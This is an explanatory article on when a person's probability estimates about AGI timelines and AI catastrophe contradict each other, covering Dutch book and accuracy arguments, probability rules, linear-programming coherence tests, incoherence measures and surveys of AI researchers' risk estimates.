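# Contradictions in a person's beliefs about AI risk: what counts as one and how to detect it

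## What makes two of a person's beliefs conflict

Two of a person's beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) conflict when the person cannot consistently hold both. For example, someone might give a 60% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, will arrive by the end of 2035, and a 50% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2040. If AGI arrives by 2035, it has also arrived by 2040, so the probability for 2040 must be at least as high as the probability for 2035. A reader can spot this conflict without knowing anything about AI or having a view on when AGI will arrive.

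### Credences, beliefs and coherence

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%). The 60% above is a credence in the claim that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. A plain belief has no number attached, so someone who says "AGI will arrive in my lifetime" simply takes that claim to be true. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) distinguishes the two by how each can be wrong. For a plain belief, a "miss is as good as a mile", but a credence can be more or less accurate. If the event happens, a credence of 80% was more accurate than 60%, and 60% was more accurate than 10%.

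A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual formula, which divides the probability that both are true by the probability of the second. So a person who gives 50% to AGI by 2040, and 15% to AGI by 2040 followed by a catastrophe, gives a 30% probability (0.15/0.50) to a catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2040.

P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Someone whose P(doom) for this century is 10% thinks there is a one in ten chance of such an outcome by 2100. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the use of P(doom), says the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community interested in probabilistic reasoning, and reached a wide public in 2023. People differ on which event they mean and by what date,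 and often specify neither. They also differ on what counts as AGI, such as whether the term covers a system that outperforms most accountants and programmers but cannot run a laboratory.

A set of credences is coherent if a person can hold all of them without breaking the rules of probability, which means that at least one probability function fits them. The rules all follow from three basic ones: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of AGI by the end of 2040 is therefore the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 plus the probability of AGI between 2036 and 2040. The person in the opening case gives 50% to AGI by the end of 2040 and 60% to AGI by the end of 2035, which leaves minus 10% for the years between 2036 and 2040. Because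 a probability cannot be negative, no probability function fits these credences.

### The argument from bets

The older of the two standard arguments that credences ought to obey these rules concerns gambling. Frank Ramsey observed in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" that a "cunning bettor" could take money from anyone who broke the rules, however events turned out. He made the remark only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti took up the idea in 1937 and used the word "coherent" for credences that don't expose a person to a Dutch book.

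The argument assumes that a person's credences match the prices at which she would buy or sell bets. Someone with the credences in the opening case then regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035, and 50 cents as a fair price for one that pays $1 if it arrives by 2040. The cunning bettor sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her, which puts her 10 cents down, and she loses money whatever happens next. If AGI arrives by 2035, both tickets pay and she loses only the 10 cents. She loses the same amount if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, because neither ticket pays. If it arrives between 2036 and 2040, only the ticket she sold pays, and she loses $1.10.

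The argument also depends on a second result. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no such set of bets exists against someone whose prices obey the rules. Hájek compares the argument without this result to a warning that anyone who breaks a certain rule will eventually die. The warning is true, but it gives no reason to keep the rule if people who keep it die too.

Most critics accept the mathematics but deny that it shows anything about belief. Joyce, following several earlier writers, objects that losing money is a practical misfortune that seems to have no bearing on whether a person's opinions represent the world well. A simpler objection is that most people never meet the cunning bettor, and anyone who does can refuse to bet. The bettor could also mistakenly take the other side of each bet, in which case the incoherent person would make a sure profit. Hájek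 adds that betting prices and credences can differ, for example when nobody could verify the outcome. Bets on human extinction have this problem, since nobody would be left to verify the outcome or collect the winnings.

A common reply is that the bets illustrate a fault that exists whether or not anyone gambles. In the AGI case, the person values the first ticket more than the second, although the second pays whenever the first does and in some other cases too. Joyce accepts that these valuations are inconsistent, but he points out that the inconsistency is in her preferences, and he wanted an argument about her beliefs.

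### The argument from accuracy

Joyce's own argument is based on how far a set of credences lies from the truth. One measure of this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn W. Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0, squares the gap between each credence and that value, and averages the results, so a lower score is better. In Joyce's example, a person gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.2 to its denial. Her score is 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1 as they should, would have scored better in both cases, with 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.

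The same holds for the two AGI dates. The nearest coherent pair to 60% and 50% is 55% and 55%, and it has the lower score in all three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Brier score of 60% and 50% | Brier score of 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2035 | 0.205 | 0.2025 |
| AGI between 2036 and 2040 | 0.305 | 0.2525 |
| No AGI by the end of 2040 | 0.305 | 0.3025 |

De Finetti had already proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival of this kind under the Brier score and related measures. Joyce argued that the result holds for any reasonable measure of accuracy, meaning any measure that satisfies a list of formal conditions, each of which he defends. Maher disputes two of these conditions in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*. He contends that Joyce's case for one is invalid, that his case for the other rests on a false premise, that neither condition is plausible,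 and that the argument fails without them.

Another objection is that a person's credences should presumably match her evidence as well as being accurate. The argument, as Pettigrew (2015) lays it out, starts from the claim that only accuracy makes a credence good from the standpoint of knowledge. Pettigrew (2013), in *Accuracy and Evidence*, examines the objection at length. In the table, the pair 55% and 55% leaves no chance that AGI arrives between 2036 and 2040, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would support such a gap. So the argument counts against the original pair without recommending this particular replacement.

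These disputes are about whether incoherence is irrational, and in what sense. Both supporters and critics of the arguments agree that 60% and 50% break the rules. The standard is also high. Hájek notes that the kind of rationality at stake suits a being who knows every logical truth. On strict readings of the rules, a person is already incoherent if she is less than certain of a mathematical theorem because she hasn't heard that anyone has proved it. Anyone with a few dozen opinions about AI probably breaks the rules somewhere, and this is not a serious fault.

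### Failing to fit together and lacking good reasons

Philosophers usually call a person structurally rational when her attitudes fit together, and substantively rational when her attitudes respond correctly to reasons, for instance when she believes what her evidence supports (Way 2022, in a review of Alex Worsnip's 2021 book *Fitting Things Together*).

A person's beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be wrong or unreasonable. Someone who in 2015 gave 90% to AGI by 2020 and 95% to AGI by 2025, on the strength of a dream, was coherent but badly wrong about 2020. Hájek similarly argues that people whose credences obey the rules of probability may make worse mistakes, such as accepting a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars, than people who lose a penny for certain. The Cosmos Institute essay blurs this distinction when it calls a P(doom) of 0% a logical impossibility on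 the ground that nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never arisen. That objection may be fair, but it is about evidence, since no rule of probability forbids giving 0% to AI catastrophe and 100% to its absence.

Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of failure are related. John Broome is the philosopher most closely associated with keeping them apart, and Worsnip (2018), in *Reasons, Rationality, Reasoning*, places the separation at the heart of Broome's work. Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, argues against defining rationality as responding correctly to reasons. He holds that rationality forbids contradictory beliefs, but in *Is rationality normative?* (2007) he finds no satisfactory argument that this gives anyone a reason to avoid them. Worsnip counts both kinds of rationality as genuine and thinks that neither reduces to the other. Kiesewetter, in *Review of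 Fitting Things Together*, suspects that Worsnip and Broome differ here mostly over how to use the word "rationality".

Kiesewetter himself favours a rival view, on which incoherence is irrational because it guarantees that at least one of the attitudes lacks adequate support. The AGI case fits this view, since it is hard to see how the same evidence could support both a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2040. Worsnip thinks that in other cases incoherent attitudes can each have adequate support, as when someone's preferences are circular but her reasons permit each one individually. On either account, the fault lies in the combination, so it does not show which estimate is wrong. The person could restore coherence by lowering the first or raising the second.

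In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip also proposes a general account of what incoherent attitudes have in common. Anyone who holds them is disposed to give up at least one as soon as she is fully aware of having them all, and this disposition is part of what makes them beliefs or intentions. He describes a philosopher with a free Saturday who prefers writing an article to volunteering, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to writing the article. The philosopher can keep these preferences because he only compares two options at a time. If he stated all three together, he would sound as if he were joking. Similarly, a person might give a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 in one interview and a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 in another that week, without ever comparing the figures. Shown both, she would very likely revise one or explain that she had meant different things by AGI.

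*Fitting Things Together* presents the idea as a test for incoherence. Fink objects in *What (in)coherence is not* that the test cannot assess every combination of attitudes and that it counts people as incoherent merely for having a single attitude. Way observes that it also seems to count anyone who fails to draw an obvious conclusion from her beliefs as incoherent, although many philosophers deny that people must believe every consequence of what they think. Worsnip himself admits that a person who sees clearly that she ought to do something and still does not intend to do it is a hard case, and he answers that incoherence comes in degrees. He also leaves open whether the rules of probability pass his test. This limits the test's use for forecasts, because some violations only show up after a calculation, and a person could look at three incompatible percentages without feeling any urge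 to change them. Her willingness to revise her forecasts is therefore useful evidence that they conflict, but being comfortable with them does not show that they are consistent.

Fullhart and Martinez, in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, hold that attitudes are coherent, roughly, when it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at once. Most people would give a similar explanation of why "AGI will arrive by 2035" conflicts with "AGI will not arrive before 2050". Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, think that coherence requires more than the absence of conflict, because otherwise a set of unrelated opinions would qualify. The probabilistic definition requires only the absence of conflict, so it counts 60% for AGI by 2035 and 10% for rain tomorrow as coherent.

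### Conditions for a contradiction

Two statements about AI reveal a contradiction in a person's beliefs only if the same person believes both. The Cosmos Institute essay puts Eliezer Yudkowsky's P(doom) at roughly 95 to 100% and Geoffrey Hinton's at around 10 to 20%. Even if both had exactly the same event in mind, neither would have contradicted himself. At least one of them would have misjudged the evidence, or they would have started from different assumptions. Similarly, a company doesn't contradict itself when its chief executive and chief scientist publish different forecasts, unless it adopts both figures as its own.

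A person must also hold both beliefs at the same time for them to conflict. Someone who in 2022 put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 20% and now puts it at 60% has changed her mind, whether or not she had good reasons to.

The two beliefs must also be about the same event as the person understands it. Hájek gives the example of Venus, which ancient observers called Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. A person can rationally doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus, even though it is necessarily true. People also use "AGI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" loosely, so an interviewer who treats two of these terms as synonyms may wrongly conclude that a speaker has contradicted herself. Deadlines and suppositions must match too. A 10% chance of catastrophe this century need not conflict with a 30% chance of catastrophe supposing that AGI arrives by 2040.

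Finally, two figures conflict only if they are the same kind of estimate. A researcher may say that her own arguments point to a P(doom) of 40%, then give 15% as her all-things-considered estimate, which takes into account other people's opinions and her own possible errors. These figures don't conflict, because 15% is her actual credence and 40% is what it would be if she relied only on her own arguments.

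### Three grades of conflict

A strict contradiction is a set of views that are inconsistent given only the meanings of the words and the rules of logic and probability. The opening case is one if the person means the same thing by AGI both times. Believing outright both that AGI will arrive by 2060 and that it will never arrive is another.

Many suspected contradictions depend on an assumption the person has not stated. Suppose she gives 70% to AGI by 2035 and has a P(doom) of 5% for the period up to 2100. These figures conflict only if she also thinks AGI is very dangerous, for example that the chance of catastrophe by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2035, is at least 50%. Her P(doom) would then have to be at least 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%. A critic who finds her figures absurd together may hold this assumption when she does not. An unstated claim that is needed for two views to conflict is a bridging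 premise, and the result is a conflict given a premise. She can reject the premise and keep both figures, but the figures still commit her to a chance of catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2035, of at most 0.05/0.70, or about 7%.

Stating two beliefs in full, with the event, deadline and condition of each, can either resolve an apparent conflict or confirm it. Suppose a person puts P(doom) at 3% on one page of an essay and at 20% on another. These estimates are consistent if the first is for human extinction by 2030 and the second is for extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100, which covers more outcomes and seventy more years. If the two figures were swapped, they would strictly contradict each other, because the second event includes the first and so cannot be less likely.

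## The probability rules that one person's AI forecasts must obey

It is quicker to learn the useful consequences of the three basic rules of probability than to derive them each time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten and uses them to test language models that make forecasts. The table gives eight of them, each with a set of AI forecasts that breaks it. P(A) is the person's credence in A, and P(B if A) is her credence in B given A.

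| Rule | Formula | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 40% that AGI arrives by the end of 2040, 70% that it does not |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), when A and B are equivalent | 40% for AGI by the end of 2040, 50% for AGI before 1 January 2041 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), when A implies B | 10% for human extinction from AI by 2100, 7% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 |
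| Bounds on "and" | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 80% for AGI by 2040, 70% for a global AI treaty by 2040, 40% for both |
| Bounds on "or" | the larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, 5% for a catastrophic pandemic by 2100, 20% for at least one of them |
| "And" with "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | The same 10% and 5%, with 12% for at least one and 1% for both |
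| Chain rule | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 60% for AGI by 2040, 20% for loss of human control if so, 20% for both |
| Weighted average | P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) + P(B if not A) × P(not A) | 5% for catastrophe with a treaty, 20% without one, 25% overall |

### Negations and implications

The negation rule applies whenever exactly one of two claims must be true. It does not apply to "AGI will go well" and "AGI will cause a catastrophe", because AGI might never arrive or might have middling results, so a person can give 30% to one and 20% to the other. If two claims cannot both be true but might both be false, their probabilities must add up to at most 100%. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who violates this limit by giving both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election.

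The consequence rule covers the opening case of AGI by 2035 and by 2040, and any longer series of deadlines. Someone who gives 10% to AGI by 2030, 40% by 2035, 35% by 2040 and 60% by 2050 has broken the rule once, where the probability falls between 2035 and 2040. The rule also applies to causes, as in the table's example, because extinction from AI is one kind of extinction. It is easy to give extinction from AI a higher probability than extinction from any cause when the two questions come up in different conversations, one about AI and the other about the long-term future.

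"A and B" implies A, so adding detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. But a detailed story often sounds more likely than a bare claim. A person might give 15% to an AI catastrophe by 2040 and then, after hearing how hackers could use AI to disable power grids, give 25% to a catastrophe of that kind by 2040. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) cites it among the well-studied ways people's credences break the probability rules.

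Paleka and colleagues also suggest a check on comparisons. A person contradicts herself if she says that a pandemic is more likely than AI to end civilisation this century but gives the pandemic 3% and AI 10%, even though she made the comparison in words.

### Bounds on "and" and "or"

The upper bound on "and" comes from the consequence rule. The lower bound comes from counting the ways the combination can fail. In the table's example, the person gives a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040 and a 30% chance that the world won't sign a treaty by then. The chance of at least one of these failures is highest if they never happen together, and even then it is only 50%. That leaves at least a 50% chance of both AGI and a treaty, so her 40% is too low.

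Any figure from 50% to 70% would have been coherent. Multiplying 80% by 70% gives 56%, which is right only if neither event makes the other more or less likely. Someone who expects rapid progress to frighten governments into signing could reasonably say 68%. A critic who multiplies the two figures and accuses her of a mistake has added a bridging premise that the events are independent.

The person in the table gives 10% to an AI catastrophe and 5% to a catastrophic pandemic. Her probability for "or", meaning that at least one happens, must lie between 10%, if every such pandemic is also an AI catastrophe, and 15%, if the two never occur together. If she gives 12% to at least one, then by the equation that links "and" with "or" she must give 3% to both. She might expect some overlap because she thinks someone could use AI to design a pathogen.

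### The chain rule and the weighted average

The chain rule is the formula for conditional probability rewritten as a multiplication. A person who gives 60% to AGI by 2040, and 20% to loss of control if it arrives by then, must give 12% to both happening. The rule extends to longer chains, and multi-step estimates of P(doom) depend on it. Someone who gives 80% to AGI by 2040, 50% to the AGI seeking power if it arrives by then, and 40% to catastrophe if both of these happen must give 16% to all three happening. Each percentage must be conditional on all the steps before it.

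Under the weighted-average rule, an overall probability must lie between the conditional ones. If a person thinks that catastrophe has a 5% chance with a treaty and a 20% chance without one, her overall probability cannot be 25%, however likely she thinks a treaty is. If she gives a treaty a 30% chance, her overall probability should be 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 20%, or 15.5%. If she instead gives catastrophe a 10% chance overall, the same conditional probabilities commit her to a two in three chance of a treaty, even if she has never thought about it.

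### A worked case

Suppose a person gives an 80% probability to AGI by 2040, 30% to catastrophe by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2040, and 5% to catastrophe by 2100 overall. These figures are a strict contradiction if she means the same thing by her terms throughout. None of them is unusual, and she might well give them in answer to separate questions.

By the chain rule, the chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and a catastrophe follows by 2100 is 0.80 × 0.30, or 24%. Her overall figure for a catastrophe by 2100 includes this case, so by the consequence rule it must be at least 24%. It can be higher, because a catastrophe might also happen in the 20% of cases where AGI has not arrived by 2040. If a catastrophe were certain in those cases, the total would be 44%. Her overall figure must therefore be between 24% and 44%, but she gave 5%.

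She can restore coherence by changing any one of the three figures. The middle column below shows the smallest change to each that works. All of these changes imply zero chance of a catastrophe if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040. Few people believe that, since AGI might arrive in 2045 and cause one then. The last column shows the changes needed if she puts that chance at 2%.

| Figure she changes | No chance of catastrophe without AGI by 2040 | A 2% chance of catastrophe without AGI by 2040 |
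|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now 5% | 24% | 24.4% |
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2040, now 30% | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| AGI by 2040, now 80% | 16.7% | 10.7% |

The repairs lead to very different outlooks. If she raises the overall figure, she thinks there is about a one in four chance of disaster this century. If she cuts the conditional figure, she still expects AGI soon but thinks it is fairly safe. If she cuts the chance of AGI by 2040, she still thinks early AGI would be dangerous but doubts it will come. She could also move all three part of the way, for instance to 70%, 15% and 11%. The right choice depends on why she gave each figure.

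### Testing many statements at once

Each rule in the table covers only a few statements, so a set of twenty forecasts from one person needs a test that covers them all together. The general method is to list every possible combination of outcomes and look for probabilities for those combinations that reproduce all of her forecasts. None of these probabilities can be negative, and they must add up to 100%.

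In the worked case there are four combinations, and her figures fix the weight of each one.

| Combination | Weight |
|---|---|
| AGI by 2040 and catastrophe by 2100 | 24% |
| AGI by 2040 and no catastrophe | 56% |
| No AGI by 2040 and catastrophe by 2100 | −19% |
| No AGI by 2040 and no catastrophe | 39% |

The weights add up to 100%, and the two rows with AGI add up to 80%, as they should. But the two rows with a catastrophe can only add up to 5% if one of them is negative, so no probability function fits.

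Usually the forecasts do not fix every weight, so many different sets of weights have to be considered. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, does this automatically. Each unconditional forecast becomes an equation in which the weights of the combinations that make the claim true add up to the stated credence. A conditional forecast also becomes a linear equation. For example, if the forecast is a 30% chance of catastrophe given AGI, the weight on AGI with catastrophe must equal 30% of the total weight on AGI.

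Researchers have discovered this test several times, according to *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014). George Boole proposed a version in the nineteenth century, and Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 that it could be done with linear programming. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, brought the method to artificial intelligence, where builders of expert systems wanted to combine uncertain rules from human experts. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that, by a theorem of de Finetti's, credences pass the test exactly when they are safe from a Dutch book.

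The test can find conflicts that comparing forecasts two at a time would miss. De Bona and Finger give an abstract example that works well with AI forecasts. A person gives a 50% chance to AGI arriving by 2040 and causing a catastrophe by 2100, a 50% chance to AGI arriving by 2040 without a catastrophe by 2100, and an 80% chance to AGI arriving by 2040. The columns show weights that fit each pair of these forecasts.

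| Combination | Fits both 50% figures | Fits 50% for AGI with catastrophe, and 80% for AGI | Fits 50% for AGI without catastrophe, and 80% for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and catastrophe | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| AGI and no catastrophe | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| No AGI by 2040 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Any two of her three forecasts are consistent, but all three together are not. The two 50% figures add up to 100%, which would make AGI certain to arrive by 2040, but she gives that only an 80% chance. She may well have meant the 50% figures as the chances of a bad and a good result if AGI arrives. In that case, she gives AGI with a bad result and AGI with a good result a 40% chance each, and the three forecasts are consistent.

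"If P then Q" in a forecast is normally best read as a conditional probability. Nilsson's first example uses it as logicians do, so that the sentence is true whenever P is false or Q is true, but few people use "if" this way when they make forecasts. In the logician's sense, "If AGI arrives by 2040, there will be a catastrophe by 2100" is true in every future without AGI by 2040. If the person in the worked case had meant her 30% as a credence in that sentence, 20 of the 30 points would come from futures without AGI by 2040, leaving 10% for AGI by 2040 and a catastrophe. Her overall figure of 5% would still be too low, but the minimum would be 10% instead of 24%.

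Conditional forecasts also pose a difficulty when the person gives their condition zero probability. In the version of the test that De Bona and Finger adopt, any such forecast passes. Someone who is certain that AGI will not arrive by 2040 could then give 30% to catastrophe if it does and 90% to no catastrophe if it does, and still pass, although the two figures add up to 120%. De Finetti treated conditional probabilities as basic, and his approach still tests a conditional forecast when its condition has probability zero. Checking for coherence in his sense requires solving a series of linear programs. His version is better suited to AGI sceptics, who are often willing to discuss what would happen if they were wrong.

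Long lists of claims can make the test slow. Ten unrelated yes-or-no claims have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) classes the general problem as NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the list grows. One person's AI forecasts are rarely this hard to check, because many combinations are impossible. Ten deadlines for AGI produce only eleven possibilities, since it arrives before the first deadline, between two neighbouring ones, or after the last. De Bona and Finger also note that any coherent set of forecasts can be matched by putting weights on at most one more combination than there are forecasts, so 21 scenarios are always enough to account for twenty coherent forecasts.

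A free function for the programming language R, described in R-universe's *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, takes a list of stated probabilities and returns the lowest and highest values that another probability can have. Given the 80% and 30% from the worked case, the bounds on the probability of catastrophe by 2100 are 24% and 44%. If the stated probabilities contradict one another, the function returns "NA", according to its manual, *Probability Inference for Propositional Logic*.

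Sometimes the bounds are surprisingly wide. In one of R-universe's examples, a hypothesis has a 70% chance given one piece of evidence and an 80% chance given another. Its chance given both can be anything from 0% to 100%. Likewise, a person might give 10% to catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2035 and 10% if a single company controls the first AGI. She can still give 60% to catastrophe if both happen, provided she thinks the combination is unlikely enough.

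### Measuring the size of a violation

The linear-programming test only gives a yes or no. Someone whose credences in a claim and its negation add up to 101% fails, and so does someone whose credences add up to 160%. Paleka and colleagues object that this is too crude for real forecasters. An election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next still has some value. De Bona and Staffel similarly argue that if coherence is an ideal nobody fully reaches, it should be possible to say how close a person has come.

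The simplest measure is the distance from the person's credences to the nearest coherent set. Nilsson had suggested repairing inconsistent probabilities by moving to a "nearby" consistent point, perhaps adjusting some figures more than others. De Bona and Staffel describe several ways to measure the distance. The easiest is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes. In the opening case, with 60% for AGI by 2035 and 50% for AGI by 2040, the distance is 0.10, because lowering the first figure by ten points makes the two coherent and no smaller total change would. For the set with two figures of 50% and one of 80%, the distance is 0.20.

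A person's guaranteed betting loss is another possible measure, but it doubles if the stakes double, even though her opinions haven't changed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the guaranteed loss by a measure of the size of the bets. In one of their examples, a bookmaker sets a price of 60 cents on each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if an event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Whoever buys both spends $1.20 to win back $1, a certain loss of 20 cents. The rate of loss is 0.1 if this is divided by the total stakes of $2, or 0.2 if it is divided by the largest single stake of $1.

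The choice of divisor matters when someone has made several mistakes. Suppose a person gives 60% to AGI by 2040 and 60% to no AGI by then, and makes the same mistake about a global AI treaty by 2040. Bets on both topics would cost her 40 cents on total stakes of $4, which is the same rate of 0.1 as with one mistake. Dividing by the largest stake, $1, gives 0.4, twice the rate for one mistake. The largest stake is the better divisor for judging a person's views as a whole because the resulting rate reflects both mistakes.

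De Bona and Staffel use an equivalent method, limiting each bet to a $1 stake. With that limit, the largest guaranteed loss equals the Manhattan distance, as long as none of the credences are conditional. With the three forecasts of 50%, 50% and 80%, for example, a bettor sells the person two $1 tickets at 50 cents each, one on AGI with a catastrophe and one on AGI without, and buys a $1 ticket on AGI from her for 80 cents. This leaves her 20 cents down. If AGI arrives by 2040, one of her tickets pays $1 and she owes $1 on the ticket she sold. If it does not, no ticket pays. She loses 20 cents either way, which matches the distance of 0.20.

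De Bona and Finger show that measuring only the smallest group of forecasts that conflict can understate the violation. Suppose the person gives 51%, not 50%, to AGI with a catastrophe and keeps the other two figures. The 51% and the 50% now conflict on their own because they add up to 101%, and the 80% for AGI belongs to no smallest conflicting group. Ignoring the 80% would make the violation look tiny, but if she corrects the 51% to 50%, the three forecasts still conflict by a wide margin. De Bona and Finger prove that no measure can give zero only to coherent sets, change smoothly as the figures change, and also ignore every forecast outside the smallest conflicting groups. They relax the last requirement. Anyone who repairs one conflict should then retest the whole set.

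*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) objects to using betting losses to measure incoherence. It accepts that exposure to a Dutch book is a sure sign that a person's credences guide her actions worse than they need to, but denies that the size of the exposure measures how much worse. It recommends strictly proper scoring rules instead, such as the Brier score, which grade forecasts so that a person can expect the best score only by reporting what she really thinks.

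Paleka and colleagues combine betting with a scoring rule of this kind. They imagine a market maker, a dealer who quotes the person's credences as prices and changes each price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q gains ln q − ln p if the claim is true, and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee, whatever happens. For a credence a in a claim and a credence b in its negation, it is

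V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

With credences of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are √0.20 = 0.4472 and √0.30 = 0.5477. They add up to 0.9949, so V is about 0.010. The trader earns this by moving the price of the claim to about 45% and the price of its negation to about 55%. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

With credences of 0.01 and 0.89, the square roots are √0.0011 = 0.0332 and √0.8811 = 0.9387, which add up to 0.9718, so V is about 0.057. The totals of this pair and the previous one both differ from 1 by 0.1, but this pair's violation is more than five times as large on this metric. The table compares them with two other pairs.

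| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Manhattan distance | Arbitrage metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| 1% | 89% | 0.10 | 0.057 |

The difference arises because the trader's profit depends on ratios. Someone who gives 60% to the negation of a claim leaves 40% for the claim, which is not far from 50%. Someone who gives 89% to "AI will not cause a catastrophe this century" leaves 11% for a catastrophe, which is eleven times her stated 1%. Moving from 1% to 11% also takes much stronger evidence than moving from 40% to 50%. The first move requires evidence about twelve times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while the second requires evidence only one and a half times as likely.

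Paleka and colleagues say that treating the two violations as equal is counter-intuitive in many applications. But it makes sense for some purposes. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, a gap of ten percentage points changes the expected number of deaths by 100 million, whether the gap is between 1% and 11% or between 40% and 50%. A government weighing the costs and benefits of a safety measure may care more about that change in expected deaths than about the ratio between the two probabilities.

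The metric also works for conditional forecasts. In the worked case, the chain rule requires 24% where the person gave 5%, so V = −2 ln( √(0.24 × 0.05) + √(0.76 × 0.95) ), or about 0.083, which is eight times the threshold. Paleka and colleagues derive this formula for a credence in both events happening, but it gives the same result for her credence in catastrophe with or without AGI by 2040, because a catastrophe without AGI by then would only increase the trader's profit. The trader's final prices are about 77% for AGI by 2040, 15% for catastrophe if it arrives by then, and 11% for catastrophe overall. These prices are coherent, but they are a compromise calculated from her three figures, and she may have no reason to believe any of them.

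## Uncertainty and mixed outlooks that are not contradictions

The rules of probability restrict how a person's credences relate to one another, but they don't require her to be confident of anything. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100 is uncertain about when it will arrive, but she is coherent because the probabilities never fall as the deadline gets later. Similarly, a person who gives extinction from AI an 8% chance can sincerely say both "I expect AI to go well" and "AI might kill everyone", though the two can sound contradictory in conversation.

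### Optimists who give weight to disaster

Many AI researchers have a mixed outlook of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

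Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48.4% still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, or about a third of all respondents. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes. An optimist might give 30% to extremely good effects, 35% to good ones, 15% to neutral ones, 12% to bad ones and 8% to extremely bad ones. These figures add up to 100%, and good outcomes are more than three times as likely as bad ones. This optimist would contradict herself only if she also said something that rules out the 8%, such as that extinction is impossible.

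AI Impacts put similar questions to researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, and the mean was 18%, according to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted took part, so the figures may not represent the field. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. That may be so, but disagreement between researchers doesn't show that any one of them holds conflicting views.

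### Ranges instead of exact numbers

Many people would rather say "somewhere between 2% and 20%" than give a single number. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of such ranges, known as imprecise probability, in a 1991 book. Under its basic test, a person's ranges are compatible if it is possible to pick one number from each range so that together the numbers obey the rules of probability. Linear programming can check this too, with inequalities replacing some of the equations.

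Suppose a person puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 50–90%, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2040 at 10–30%, and the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2–20%. Her ranges are compatible because she could consistently hold 60%, 15% and 10%. With those numbers, the chance of AGI by 2040 followed by catastrophe is 60% × 15% = 9%, which leaves 1% for a catastrophe without AGI by 2040.

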